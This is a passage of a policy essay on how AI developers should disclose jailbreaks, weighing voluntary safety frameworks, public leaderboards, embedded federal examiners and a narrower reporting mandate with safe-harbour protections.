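The main weakness of leaving disclosure to developers is that their promises can be very loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50% for information sharing because its framework relied on words such as "may" and "aim to". The company said it aimed to tell governments about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but only where this would help safety, so it could keep that promise without telling anyone.

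Market pressure is also weak when the likely victims aren't customers. Public rankings add some pressure, but a company can ignore a bad ranking. Gray Swan publishes safety results for 78 models while keeping its test questions private. FAR.AI published its own ranking of safeguards and proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that leading developers already use (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*).

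A legal mandate would cover companies that refuse to join voluntary schemes. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for much more than mandatory reports. Under it, government agencies would publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks, with full access to facilities and models. Military contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties if harm followed.

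Examiners inside a company could see a jailbreak report on the day it arrived, so they wouldn't depend on the company's account of it. But they could become too sympathetic to the people they worked with, a familiar worry in bank supervision. Officials who had the full jailbreak method might use it for spying, or shut down a product over a minor flaw. And a national law is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that releases its model for anyone to download.

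A narrower law could avoid some of these problems by requiring every large developer to accept jailbreak reports, acknowledge them within a few days, and tell a clearinghouse about the most severe ones without sending the working prompt. The duty would begin when a developer confirmed that a jailbreak worked on its own model, so warning rivals would create no new duty for a company that had already reported the jailbreak.

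The rivals might still prefer not to be warned, because they would have to report any flaw the warning helped them find. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested safe-harbour arrangements to encourage disclosure. A legislature could apply the idea here by barring regulators from penalising a company for a jailbreak that it promptly reported and fixed, while keeping penalties for concealment. Victims should still be able to sue, since a company could otherwise escape responsibility for weak safeguards by reporting the jailbreak.
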